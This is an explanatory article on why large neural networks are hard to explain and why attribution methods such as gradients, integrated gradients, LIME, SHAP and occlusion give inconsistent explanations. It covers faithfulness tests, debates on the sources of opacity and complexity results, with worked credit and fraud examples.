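# Why large neural networks are hard to explain and why their explanations are inconsistent

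## What is an explanation of a neural network, and when are two of them inconsistent?

A neural network is a mathematical model that turns an input, such as a loan application or a photograph, into an output, such as a credit score or a label. It does so in many small arithmetic steps, using numbers that a computer has adjusted to fit past examples. An explanation of a network is an account of why it produced a particular output, or of how it behaves in general. A bank needs one to tell applicants why it refused them a loan, and a doctor needs one to judge whether a diagnosis rests on relevant evidence. Researchers have developed dozens of methods for explaining networks, and these often give different reasons for the same output.

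Explanations are most useful when a model is accurate for the wrong reasons. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) examined a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism, using a support vector machine rather than a neural network. It sorted 94% of unseen posts correctly. The paper's explanation method showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

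### Layers, weights and training

A network consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. A common choice is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero: $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(z, 0)$. The outputs of one layer become the inputs of the next. The first layer takes in the input features, which are single pieces of information such as a person's income or one pixel of an image, and the last layer produces the score or label.

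The non-linear step is needed because a weighted sum of weighted sums is just another weighted sum, so without it a hundred layers would reduce to one. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) uses the small example $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, which has one input and one ReLU. The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1 for all larger x. In a realistic network, a single prediction can take millions of multiplications, too many for anyone to follow, as Christoph Molnar notes in the textbook chapter *Methods Overview*.

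Training sets the weights. The computer starts from random values, compares the network's outputs with the correct answers in the training data, shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. The random choices are mainly the starting weights and the order of the examples, and a number called the seed fixes them. A new seed usually leads to different weights. The two networks may still compute the same function because, as Sundararajan and colleagues point out, a network can have more degrees of freedom than it needs to represent the function. Or they may be equally accurate but give different outputs for some inputs.

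### Kinds of explanation

A local explanation concerns one prediction, such as a refused loan, while a global explanation concerns the model's behaviour over a whole dataset. Permutation importance, a global method, shuffles one feature's values across the dataset and measures how much the model's error grows. Ribeiro and colleagues note that a feature can be important overall but unimportant near a particular case, or the reverse, so local and global explanations can differ without either being wrong.

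A person can directly read a short decision tree or a linear formula with a few weights, so such models need no separate explanation method. For most networks, the explanation is post hoc, meaning that a separate method computes it after training. Models do not divide sharply into these two groups. A reader can interpret a linear model with hundreds of weights one weight at a time, but hardly as a whole. Molnar would call only the simplest models "entirely interpretable", if any.

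Many post hoc explanations are attributions, which give each input feature a score for how much it contributed to the output. These scores describe the model, not the world. A large negative score for a loan applicant's income shows that the model's output depended on income in this case, but not that a pay rise would make the applicant more likely to repay. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) call confusing the two a major source of misinterpretation in high-stakes fields.

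### How the main methods compute attributions

The simplest method takes the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when one input feature changes slightly. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) motivates this method with a linear model. If an image classifier multiplied each pixel by a weight and added up the results, the size of each weight would show how important its pixel was. A deep network is not linear, but a linear function approximates it very close to any given image, and the weights of that function are the gradient. A saliency map shows the gradient as a picture, brightest at the pixels where "a small change would most change the prediction" (*Introduction to Computer Vision*, 2026). Computing the map takes only one backward pass through the network.

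Its weakness is that it describes only the immediate surroundings of the input. Take x = 2 in the one-ReLU network. The curve is flat there, so the gradient is 0 and x gets no credit, although raising x from 0 to 2 is the only thing that lifted the output from 0 to 1. Sundararajan and colleagues designed integrated gradients to repair this. The method needs a baseline, a reference input that stands for the features being absent, such as a black image. It moves in a straight line from the baseline $b$ to the actual input $x$, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by the distance that the feature has travelled:

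$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - b_i)\int_0^1 g_i\bigl(b + t\,(x - b)\bigr)\,dt$$

Here $g_i$ is the gradient for feature $i$, and $t$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input.

For x = 2 and a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The attribution is the average gradient, 1/2, times the distance from the baseline, 2, which gives 1. In general, the attributions add up to the difference between the network's outputs at the input and at the baseline. A computer approximates the integral with 20 to 300 gradient calculations.

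Occlusion covers or replaces part of the input and records the change in the output, so it needs no gradients. Zeiler and Fergus introduced it in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013). They covered one part of an image after another with a grey square to find out whether a classifier had located the object or was relying on the background.

LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, approximates a complicated model near a single input with a simple one. It switches off random parts of the input (words in a text, patches of an image) and runs the model on each altered copy. It then fits a linear formula with a limited number of features to the results, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. The formula's coefficients are the attributions. Ribeiro and colleagues warned that if the model is highly nonlinear even close to the input, there may be no faithful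 linear explanation.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built a family of methods, SHAP, on a rule from game theory, the Shapley value. The rule divides a payout among players who earned it together. Here the players are the features, and the payout is the difference between this prediction and the average prediction. Molnar's chapter *Shapley Values* offers a picture: the features enter a room in random order, and each newcomer changes the prediction by some amount. The Shapley value of a feature is the average of that amount over all possible orders. For feature $i$ out of a set $N$ of $d$ features,

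$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $S$ is the group of features added before feature $i$, $v(S)$ is the model's average prediction when only the values of the features in $S$ are known, and the fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$.

An example in lecture slides from the LMU Munich course Interpretable Machine Learning uses a random forest, which averages many decision trees, to predict bicycle rentals from humidity, temperature and wind speed. For one day it predicts 2,573 rentals, against an average of 4,515. Adding humidity first raises the prediction by 120. Adding it after temperature alone lowers the prediction by 27, after wind speed alone raises it by 91, and after both lowers it by 50. Weighting these effects by 2/6, 1/6, 1/6 and 2/6 gives humidity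 a Shapley value of 34. Temperature gets −1,654 and wind speed −322, and the three values add up to the difference of −1,942 between the prediction and the average. The single value of 34 doesn't show that the effect of humidity changes sign depending on which other features are already known.

Three features make eight groups to evaluate, and twenty make more than a million, so practical versions of SHAP evaluate only a sample of them. They also need values for the features left out of each group. They usually draw these values at random from other cases in the data, which then serve as the baseline.

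### A credit score worked by hand

For a linear model all this averaging is unnecessary. Suppose that a bank scores applicants with the formula

score = 500 + 2 × income − 40 × missed payments,

where income is in thousands of dollars. The average applicant earns 50 and has missed one payment, so the average score is 560. One applicant earns 40 and has missed three payments. The score is 500 + 80 − 120 = 460, which is 100 points below average.

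Now let the features enter one at a time. If income enters first, with missed payments still at the average, the score falls from 560 to 540, a change of −20. Missed payments then bring it down to 460, a change of −80. In the other order, missed payments bring the score from 560 to 480, again −80, and income brings it to 460, again −20. The order makes no difference, so the Shapley values are −20 and −80. Each one is the weight times the feature's distance from its mean: 2 × (40 − 50) and −40 × (3 − 1). Lundberg and Lee give this as a general result for linear models with independent features:

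$$\phi_i = w_i\,(x_i - \mathrm{E}[x_i])$$

Their printed version starts the sum at the constant term, here 500. For the numbers to add up, it must start at the average prediction, here 560, as in their general definition of SHAP.

Anyone who has the weights and the averages can therefore write down the explanation of any decision without running an explanation method. Occlusion that replaces a feature with its average gives the same −20 for income and −80 for missed payments, and so do integrated gradients with the average applicant as baseline. The plain gradient gives the weights themselves, 2 points per thousand dollars and −40 points per missed payment. Even for this model, though, explanations that use a baseline need the same one to agree. Integrated gradients from a baseline of zero give income +80 and missed payments −120, so income now counts in the applicant's favour. Both answers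 are arithmetically right, because the applicant's income is low for this bank's customers but high compared with no income.

### Four kinds of inconsistency

Two explanations are inconsistent when they give different reasons where a user would expect the same ones. Kinds of inconsistency differ in what changed between the two explanations.

| Term | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
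| Method disagreement | The explanation method | The model and the input |
| Input instability | The input, very slightly | The method and the model |
| Retraining instability | The trained model, for instance through a new seed | The method, the input and the task |
| Change with the training data | The examples or labels used in training | The method, the input and the task |

Retraining a model can change its explanations even when the data stay the same, because many models may fit the same data almost equally well. Statisticians call these models the Rashomon set. Methods that rely on random samples, such as LIME, can also give different explanations from run to run for the same model and input. *Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (2025) measures this variation as the average correlation among ten explanations generated independently for one prediction.

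The vocabulary varies between papers. *Knowing What You Cannot Explain* uses "stability" for the similarity of explanations under changes to the input, the training data or the model's settings, which covers most of the table. Lundberg and Lee use "consistency" to mean that if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever other features are present, that feature's attribution must not fall. A method can be consistent in this sense and still give unstable explanations.

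Some differences between explanations are also correct. If a retrained network relies on a different feature than the original did, its explanation should change.

### Measuring the agreement of two explanations

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists about what they count as disagreement between explanations. Twenty-one considered the set of top features the most critical information in an explanation. Eighteen looked at the order of the top features, and 19 looked at whether a feature pushed the output up or down. One interviewee had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another. Twenty-four thought that scores from different methods were not on the same scale, so almost nobody compared the raw numbers.

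Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into measures. Suppose that two methods explain the same refused loan as follows, with ranks by absolute size.

| Input feature | Method A | Rank in A | Method B | Rank in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | −80 | 1 | −15 | 4 |
| Debt | −50 | 2 | −60 | 1 |
| Income | −20 | 3 | +30 | 2 |
| Age of account | +10 | 4 | +5 | 5 |
| Size of loan | −5 | 5 | −25 | 3 |

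Top-k overlap, which Krishna and colleagues call feature agreement, is the number of features in both top-k lists, divided by k. With k = 3, the lists share debt and income, so the overlap is 2/3. Sign agreement counts only the shared features that have the same sign in both lists. Debt is negative in both, but income is negative in A and positive in B, so sign agreement is 1/3.

Spearman rank correlation uses the whole ranking and runs from 1 for identical orders to −1 for reversed ones. For n features without ties it equals $1 - 6\sum D^2 / (n(n^2-1))$, where $D$ is the difference between a feature's two ranks. Here the squared differences are 9, 1, 1, 1 and 4, which sum to 16, so the correlation is 1 − 96/120 = 0.2. The same two explanations therefore look nearly unrelated on this measure but fairly similar on another.

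Top-k overlap also depends heavily on the number of features. In one experiment, Krishna and colleagues took the top five of the seven features in COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants. Any two such lists share at least three features, and two random rankings would have an average overlap of 5/7, or 0.71. For an image with thousands of pixels, an overlap of 0.71 would be strong agreement.

### Consistency and faithfulness

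Consistency is a relation between explanations, so explanations can be consistent without being faithful to the model. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) defines faithfulness as the extent to which an explanation accurately represents the model's behaviour for a particular input. If a bank gave "too many missed payments" as the reason for every refusal, its explanations would be consistent, but many of them would be false.

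Published methods can fail in much the same way as the bank's sentence. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the trained weights of image classifiers with random ones, layer by layer, and recomputed the saliency maps. This destroys whatever the network has learned, so a faithful map should change. Plain gradient maps did change. Maps from guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values when passing gradients back through each ReLU, showed no change on any of the networks or datasets, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without any access to the model. With integrated gradients, the signs of the attributions were scrambled almost at once, but the outline of a bird stayed visible after much of the network had become random, so a person comparing the pictures by eye would have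 missed the change.

*$\phi$-Table* (2025) notes that smoothing and robust training, which are used to reduce instability, can make explanations less sensitive without necessarily keeping them faithful. Two explanations can also differ and both be faithful. For example, Molnar explains why a model gave one penguin a low probability of being female. When the penguin was compared with all penguins in the data, most of its measurements pointed towards male, but when it was compared only with its own species, the reason was its body weight.

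There is no single accepted test of faithfulness. If there were, it would settle many disputes between explanations. Two common tests delete features and measure the effect on the output. Sufficiency tests whether the prediction stays the same when only the cited features remain, and comprehensiveness tests whether it changes when they are deleted. For example, suppose a model refuses a loan if the applicant's record contains a bankruptcy or a default. If an applicant has both, an explanation that cites only the bankruptcy passes on sufficiency, because the model still refuses when only the bankruptcy remains. The explanation fails on comprehensiveness, because the model still refuses on the basis of the default when the bankruptcy is deleted. Shanklin and colleagues compare these two tests and a third, infidelity, which tests whether the attributions predict how the output changes when the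 input changes. They prove that any two of the three can rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders. They attribute this to choices that the general idea of faithfulness leaves open, such as which comparisons should count, and argue that the purpose of the explanation has to guide those choices.

Sundararajan and colleagues raised another problem with deletion tests in 2017. An image with pixels altered or removed may be unlike anything in the training data, and the score may drop for that reason alone. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) therefore defines attributions as faithful only if they predict the effect of altering the input and if training covered the kind of alteration used in the test.

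## What makes a large network hard to understand?

Engineers use post hoc explanation methods because nobody can tell from a large network's weights why it made a prediction. Many authors attribute this to non-linearity. In a linear model, each missed payment lowers an applicant's score by the same number of points whatever their income, while in a network the reduction may depend on income and every other input. Anders Søgaard, a professor at the University of Copenhagen, argued in 2024 that networks are opaque because they are large, not because they are non-linear. The question remains open, partly because a property can have little effect on how hard a small model is to understand but make a large one much harder to understand.

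### Two kinds of opacity

The philosopher Paul Humphreys (2009) called a process opaque if a scientist cannot know all the factors that matter for trusting its results. Kathleen Creel (2020) distinguished between opacity in an algorithm, in the software that implements it, and in a particular run on particular hardware. Søgaard discusses only the algorithm, which can be opaque in two ways. A network has inference opacity if experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, it gives a certain output for a certain input. It has training opacity if they cannot say how its parameters resulted from the training data. A doctor could justify a cancer diagnosis in either way, by pointing to a patch on the scan that looks like a tumour or by saying that earlier patients with the same symptoms had cancer.

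Søgaard considers five properties that other writers have blamed for making networks hard to understand. Networks are large and non-linear, and they compute with continuous values. Their internal units are instrumental, in that nobody decided in advance what they would represent. Their training is incremental, which means it adjusts the weights after each small batch of examples, taken in a particular order.

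His test is to take a model that everyone regards as transparent, add one of the properties, and see whether the model becomes opaque. He uses a small decision tree and a small naive Bayes classifier, which combines separate probabilities for each feature. Removing a property from a network would be a poor test, because the network may be opaque for several reasons at once and could stay opaque even if that property was one of them.

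### Non-linearity alone

Small decision trees are non-linear, but people understand them. One of Søgaard's trees puts red cylinders and blue boxes in class 1, and red boxes and blue cylinders in class 0. No linear formula can express this rule, because changing the shape reverses the effect of the colour, but the rule is easy to apply.

He also works through an example with two thresholds in a row:

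- f(x) = 3x + 4 if x is greater than 30, and otherwise f(x) = x.
- g(x) = 4f(x) + 3 if f(x) is greater than 15, and otherwise g(x) = x.

If x is 15 or less, it exceeds neither threshold and the result is x. Between 15 and 30, it exceeds only the second, and the result is 4x + 3. Above 30, it exceeds both, and the result is 4(3x + 4) + 3, or 12x + 19. A reader can hold all three rules in mind and use them to work out that an input of 10 gives 10, 20 gives 83 and 40 gives 499.

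Søgaard calls these steps ReLUs, which is not quite right. His function jumps from 123 to about 379 as x passes 30, while the output of a ReLU network never jumps. This doesn't weaken the argument, since a short chain of real ReLUs is just as easy to follow. A long chain would be much harder to follow, but Søgaard would attribute that to its length, which is a matter of size.

He also argues, less convincingly, that networks often learn nearly linear functions and that shallow, linear networks can approximate them closely, citing experiments by Ba and Caruana. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, cite the same experiments for the more modest finding that shallow networks, which can still be non-linear, can often imitate deep ones.

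### Size and the order of training

Size alone can make a model hard to understand. Suppose a naive Bayes classifier judges film reviews by their words. It may call a 50-word review positive because four positive words outweigh two negative ones, and a 100-word review positive because eight outweigh four. As the reviews get longer, the list of words that matter becomes too long for anyone to hold in short-term memory, although the model's form is as simple as before. A decision tree with a million nested conditions is also too large for a person to follow.

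According to Søgaard, continuous values don't make a network hard to understand, because a small naive Bayes classifier uses them too and is still understandable. Instrumental units, which are hidden units that combine several inputs, don't make it hard to understand either. They resemble a quantity such as mass, which is volume times density, and a small decision tree with a condition on mass is still readable.

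A model's size does not determine its training opacity. Each parameter of a naive Bayes classifier is a simple statistic of the training data, so even in a huge model anyone can work out where a given number came from. A network with only two parameters may already be opaque, because thousands of examples have pushed each parameter up and down, the result depends on their order, and normally nobody has recorded that order. Søgaard does not count ID5R, an incremental algorithm for decision trees, as opaque, because it produces the same tree whatever order the examples arrive in.

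He concludes that size is enough to cause inference opacity and that order-dependent training is enough to cause training opacity. Non-linearity is not enough to cause either. He admits he has no proof that size is the only cause of inference opacity, but says he has found no small model in the literature that is opaque in this way.

### The case for a joint cause

Zerilli's *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* (2022) gives non-linearity a larger role. He calls a model fathomable if a person can take in all of it at once, and intelligible if a person can inspect it piece by piece. A large linear model is intelligible but not fathomable. A deep network is neither, in his view, because it combines non-linear relationships with a very large number of features, and nobody can disentangle how the features affect one another. It is only what he calls tractable, meaning that every step is an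 exact calculation that a computer can carry out.

Søgaard replies with another small model, which is non-linear but easy to understand. It takes a naive Bayes classifier's probability and reports "confident" if this is above 0.8 or below 0.2. He adds that engineers can translate networks into decision trees, so if networks are unintelligible by nature, trees should be too. Zerilli's own classification partly supports him, since it lists random forests and boosted decision trees, which are non-linear, as intelligible.

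The more serious objection is that the five properties make networks hard to understand in combination. Søgaard answers that many networks lack at least one of the five, and that some methods considered transparent, such as random forests trained on a stream of data, are large, instrumental and incremental. Small forests of this kind are easy to understand, so being both instrumental and incremental is not enough to make a model opaque. The example does not rule out the weaker claim that non-linear models become harder to understand much faster as they grow than linear ones do, because a test on small models cannot detect this effect.

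Søgaard's treatment of instrumental units has critics as well. In *How can we trust opaque systems?*, Schuster and Boge (2025) agree that size is a main source of opacity but count instrumentality as another. They draw on Boge's earlier description of weights and activations as adjustable parameters without content of their own. On this view, someone with unlimited patience could follow every step of a network and still not know what it had learned. *Deep Neural Networks and Scientific Representation* (2026) points out that single units often respond to odd mixtures of features and that some weights may have no meaning. Units in a network are therefore less like mass than Søgaard's comparison suggests, but this doesn't settle whether better tools can find meaningful internal features.

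Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026), in *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*, argue that networks are not black boxes, because people designed and built them and therefore know their mechanism. People do know the architecture and the training procedure, but this knowledge amounts to what Zerilli calls tractability. A loan applicant given a printout of every multiplication would still not know why the bank refused the loan.

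### How many linear rules a network contains

Mathematicians have studied how size and non-linearity combine by counting the linear pieces of ReLU networks. In a single layer of ReLU units with two input features, every input is a point in a plane. Each unit outputs zero on one side of a straight line and a positive number on the other, so the lines cut the plane into regions. Within each region, no unit switches on or off, and the network's output follows its own linear formula.

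One line makes two regions. A second line can cross the first and add two more, a third can cross both and add three, and so on. Ten units give at most 1 + (1 + 2 + … + 10) = 56 regions. Another way to count is 1 + 10 + 45: one region at the start, one more for each line, and one more for each of the 45 points where two lines cross. Hanin and Rolnick give the general formula for $m$ units and $n$ input features, provided that the boundaries do not line up in some special way, for instance by running parallel:

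$$\text{regions} = \sum_{i=0}^{n} \binom{m}{i}$$

A network with 100 units, 10 features and one output has only 1,201 weights and constants, but it can have up to about 19 trillion regions. Reaching that many takes both non-linearity and size. Without the ReLU step, the 1,201 numbers would reduce to a single linear formula with 11 numbers. With the ReLU step but only a handful of units, there would be few regions.

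The count overstates the difficulty because the 19 trillion formulas are not independent. The same 1,201 numbers determine all of them, and crossing a boundary normally switches only one unit on or off. Still, a formula that is correct for one applicant may not hold for another on the other side of a boundary.

In networks with several layers, the boundaries of later units can bend where they meet those of earlier ones, and the largest possible number of regions grows exponentially with the number of layers. Trained networks have far fewer regions than this maximum. Hanin and Rolnick trained networks of various shapes on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and counted the regions on planes through the space of images. Each plane passed through two training images and the origin. The count began at about half the square of the number of units and changed little over 20 passes through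 the data.

They then tried to increase the number of regions by training a network with 96 units to memorise random labels for points in a plane, a task that rewards having many regions. The formula predicts about 96²/2 = 4,608 regions at the start of training. The number rose as the network memorised more points, but never beyond a small multiple of that figure. Their earlier paper, *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019), proved a similar result for untrained networks: the average number of regions along a straight line through the input space grows only in proportion to the number of units.

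These numbers are small only in comparison with the theoretical maximum. A plane is a very thin slice of a space with 784 dimensions, one for each pixel of an MNIST image. For 96 units in the full space, Hanin and Rolnick's upper bound is no tighter than 2⁹⁶ (about 8 × 10²⁸), the number of ways to set 96 units on or off. *Empirical Bounds on Linear Regions of Deep Rectifier Networks* (Serra and Ramalingam, 2018) calls listing all the regions of a trained network prohibitive, and estimates the number from samples instead.

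For explaining a particular prediction, the regions near real data matter more than the total number. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (Patel and Montúfar, 2024) measures how densely the boundaries between regions are packed around the data. It builds on experiments by Humayun and colleagues, who found that the number of regions near the training data drops sharply late in training, while the network becomes harder to fool with small changes to the input. Patel and Montúfar saw the same pattern in similar experiments. They also proved that their measure puts an upper limit on how much the output can vary across the data, so a network with few boundaries near the data also has a fairly steady output there.

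After this drop, the linear formula that some methods use to describe a network near one input should hold over a wider area. But the network also tends to become almost flat within each region, and the formula then explains very little of why the output is what it is, as with the one-ReLU network at x = 2.

### How hard it is to compute an explanation

Computer scientists also study this question by choosing one exact definition of an explanation and asking how the computation needed to find one grows with the size of the model. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) used this method in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* to test the common belief that linear models and trees are easier to interpret than neural networks.

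Their main example is the sufficient reason, a set of features whose values fix the output whatever the values of the others. If a journal rejects every paper that has more than ten pages and a font smaller than 11 points, then those two facts are a sufficient reason for a rejection. Formally, a set of features $S$ is a sufficient reason for the output of a model $f$ on an input $x$ if

$$f(x_S;\, z_{\bar S}) = f(x) \quad \text{for every possible input } z,$$

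where the features in $S$ keep their values from $x$ and all the others take theirs from $z$. The full set of features always qualifies, so the interesting task is to find a smallest sufficient reason.

For a linear classifier, it is easy to find a smallest set of features that guarantees the decision. Suppose a bank refuses anyone with 7 or more risk points. A bankruptcy counts 5 points, a default 4, a short credit history 2 and a recent move 1, and one applicant has all four. We add up the applicant's points, largest first, until the total reaches 7. The bankruptcy alone gives 5, but the bankruptcy and default together give 9, so they guarantee a refusal whatever the other two features are. Starting with the largest gives the highest possible total for any number of features, so no smaller set can be sufficient. With 30 features there are more than a billion possible sets, but sorting the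 features by points still finds a smallest sufficient set immediately.

Sorting features by importance does not work for a decision tree, because a feature's importance depends on the branch. A computer can quickly check whether a given set of features is sufficient, but it may have to try very many sets to find the smallest. This problem is NP-complete, which means no known algorithm solves every case quickly, and most computer scientists believe none exists. For a neural network, even checking a single set is hard, since any combination of values for the remaining features might change the output. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) explains that finding the smallest set for a network is therefore one hard problem inside another, because there are exponentially many sets to consider and each is hard to check.

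The table gives both papers' results for models with yes/no inputs and outputs. "Easy" means the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size.

| Task | Linear classifier | Decision tree | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check whether a set of features is a sufficient reason | Easy | Easy | coNP-complete |
| Find a smallest sufficient reason for one prediction | Easy | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
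| Find the fewest features to change to get another output | Easy | Easy | NP-complete |
| Count the inputs that get a given output when some features are fixed | #P-complete | Easy | #P-complete |
| Find a smallest set that is sufficient for every input | coNP-complete | Easy | coNP-complete |

A coNP-complete problem is about as hard as an NP-complete one, but you can quickly check a counterexample instead of a solution. Under standard assumptions, problems marked Σ₂ᵖ (nested problems) and #P (counting problems) are harder still.

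Networks are never easier than the other two models in this table, which fits the common belief. Whether linear classifiers or trees are easier depends on the task. Trees are non-linear, yet they are the easiest of the three for counting and for finding a set that is sufficient for every input. So non-linearity alone doesn't make explanations hard to compute.

*What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir et al., 2025) studies models that combine several simpler ones by a vote. Combining just two linear classifiers already makes the explanations it considers hard to compute, although only when there are many input features, since a computer can try every combination of a few. With decision trees, the explanations are manageable for a small number of trees but not for a large number, even if every tree is tiny. These results again suggest that the difficulty depends on both size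 and form, where form includes how the parts combine as well as whether the model is linear.

In theory, depth also makes a network harder to explain. Barceló and colleagues showed that, for a restricted class of ReLU networks, finding the smallest change to the input that alters the output is harder with 36 layers than with 6, if a standard assumption in complexity theory holds.

### Many correct reasons for one decision

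Explanations can also be inconsistent because one decision can have many sufficient reasons. Suppose a bank refuses anyone with at least 10 of 20 warning signs, and an applicant has all 20. Any 10 of them form a smallest sufficient reason, so the refusal has 184,756 equally short and correct explanations, and two of these may have no warning sign in common. This model is linear and easy to understand, so opacity doesn't cause the disagreement. Bassan and colleagues proved that the number of such reasons can grow exponentially with the number of features. The usual method for finding one goes through the features in turn, dropping each if the rest remain sufficient, so the reason it finds depends on the order of the features.

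The situation is simpler for explanations of the whole model. Bassan and colleagues showed that only one minimal set of features is sufficient for every input. In the bank's case, that set contains all 20 warning signs, which is correct but not very helpful.

*Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) examines a looser definition, in which the chosen features only have to preserve the output with a certain probability. This makes shorter explanations possible, but adding a true and relevant fact can now make an explanation worse. Suppose that a bank approves everyone except self-employed people without collateral, and that all four combinations of employment and collateral are equally common. One approved applicant is self-employed and has collateral. If nothing is known about an applicant, the chance of approval is 3 in 4, but if the applicant is known to be self-employed,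 it falls to 1 in 2. An algorithm therefore cannot simply drop features one at a time and trust the result.

The problem disappears when the chance is averaged over all applicants. The chance that two applicants who match on the known features get the same decision is 62.5% if no features are known, 75% if employment is known and 100% if both are. Bassan and colleagues proved that this average never falls when a feature is added. On a fixed dataset, a computer can therefore find a minimal set of features for the model as a whole in a reasonable time, even for a neural network. The same task remains hard for a single prediction, which is what a refused applicant is asking about, so the result is more useful to an auditor.

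### What the hardness results mean in practice

These results all concern the worst case. They rule out a method that is fast and exact for every network, if the usual assumptions of complexity theory hold, but they do not show that the particular network a bank has trained is a hard case. For example, counting for linear classifiers is #P-complete in general, but Barceló and colleagues show that it becomes manageable if the weights are small whole numbers, and that a fast algorithm can closely approximate the answer whatever the weights. Neither holds for networks in general.

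Finding an explanation that is only close to the shortest can also be hard. For single predictions, Bassan and colleagues found that no fast algorithm can guarantee an explanation within any fixed factor of the shortest, even in very simple settings. A practical method can still return a short and useful explanation, but it can't guarantee that a much shorter one doesn't exist.

Most definitions of interpretability depend on what people can understand, so Barceló and colleagues do not offer computing time as the definition. Computing time can overstate or understate how hard a model is for people to understand. A network with a dozen units may belong to a class of models that is computationally hard in general, but a computer can try every input and a patient person can follow the network. In a linear classifier with a million equally weighted features, half of which must be present for a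 refusal, a computer finds a smallest sufficient reason almost instantly, but that reason contains 500,000 features.

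## Why do explanation methods disagree about the same prediction?

Explanation methods use different calculations to measure how much a feature contributed to a prediction. These calculations give the same answer for a linear model with independent features if the methods share a baseline and a scale, but they often give different answers for a non-linear model. The methods can disagree even about models small enough to work out by hand, so opacity cannot be the only cause.

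### One prediction, four explanations

Suppose that a and b are two warning signs of fraud, each running from 0 (absent) to 1 (fully present). A model with a single ReLU turns them into a risk score:

$$f(a,b) = \max(0,\; 2a + b - 2)$$

A customer with a = b = 1 gets a score of 2 + 1 − 2 = 1. A customer with only one sign gets a score of 0, because a alone makes the sum 2 − 2 = 0, and b alone makes it 1 − 2 = −1, which the ReLU replaces with 0.

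The gradient measures how the score responds to small changes in the customer's inputs. The sum inside the ReLU is positive for this customer, so a small rise in a raises the score by twice as much, and a small rise in b raises it by an equal amount. The attributions are therefore 2 for a and 1 for b, or (2, 1).

Integrated gradients, with a baseline of (0, 0), raises both signs together from 0 to 1. At a fraction t of the way, the sum inside the ReLU is 3t − 2, which is negative until t reaches 2/3. The gradient is therefore (0, 0) for the first two-thirds of the path and (2, 1) for the last third, so the average gradient is (2/3, 1/3). Because each sign rises by 1, these averages are also the attributions. They add up to 1, which is the customer's score minus the baseline's.

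Occlusion sets one feature at a time to 0. Removing either feature a or feature b lowers the score from 1 to 0, so the attributions are (1, 1). They add up to twice the score because occlusion gives each feature full credit for an effect that requires both.

To compute the Shapley values, we add the features one at a time. In either order, the first feature contributes nothing and the second contributes 1. Averaging over the two orders gives (1/2, 1/2) for a and b.

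The gradient and integrated gradients assign a twice as much importance as b, while occlusion and Shapley values assign them equal importance. The arithmetic is correct in all four. If we remove the ReLU, the model becomes the linear function 2a + b − 2, and all four methods give (2, 1), because a unit of a now always adds 2 to the output and a unit of b always adds 1.

| Method | With ReLU, baseline (0, 0) | With ReLU, baseline (1, 0) | Linear, baseline (0, 0) |
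|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (2, 1) | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |
| Integrated gradients | (2/3, 1/3) | (0, 1) | (2, 1) |
| Occlusion | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (2, 1) |
| Shapley values | (1/2, 1/2) | (0, 1) | (2, 1) |

The gradient is a rate per unit, while the other three are amounts. The gradient matches them on the linear model only because both features are exactly 1 away from the baseline.

### Interactions

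In the fraud model, neither sign has any effect alone, but together they add 1 point. This joint effect is an interaction, and it equals f(1, 1) − f(1, 0) − f(0, 1) + f(0, 0) = 1. An attribution has only one number for a and one for b, so every method needs a rule for assigning the interaction to them. Occlusion gives the whole point to each feature, and Shapley values give each feature half. A method that added each feature to the baseline on its own would give both zero. *GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge et al., 2026) proves that if two methods from a family that includes these three fill in absent features in the same way, any difference between their explanations comes from interactions.

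Integrated gradients also depend on how the model behaves when the signs are between 0 and 1. The product a × b has the same values as the fraud model when each sign is either 0 or 1, so occlusion and Shapley values give both models the same attributions. Sarpong and Commey calculate that integrated gradients give (1/2, 1/2) for the product, where a and b play identical roles, rather than the fraud model's (2/3, 1/3).

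A single score per feature can also hide what kind of interaction a model uses. Suppose another model uses the formula min(1, a + b), which gives a score of 1 if either sign is fully present. For a customer with both signs, the Shapley values are again (1/2, 1/2). But disproving one sign lowers the score to 0 under the first model and doesn't change it under the second. Occlusion distinguishes the two models, but it gives both signs a score of zero under the second, although together they account for the entire result.

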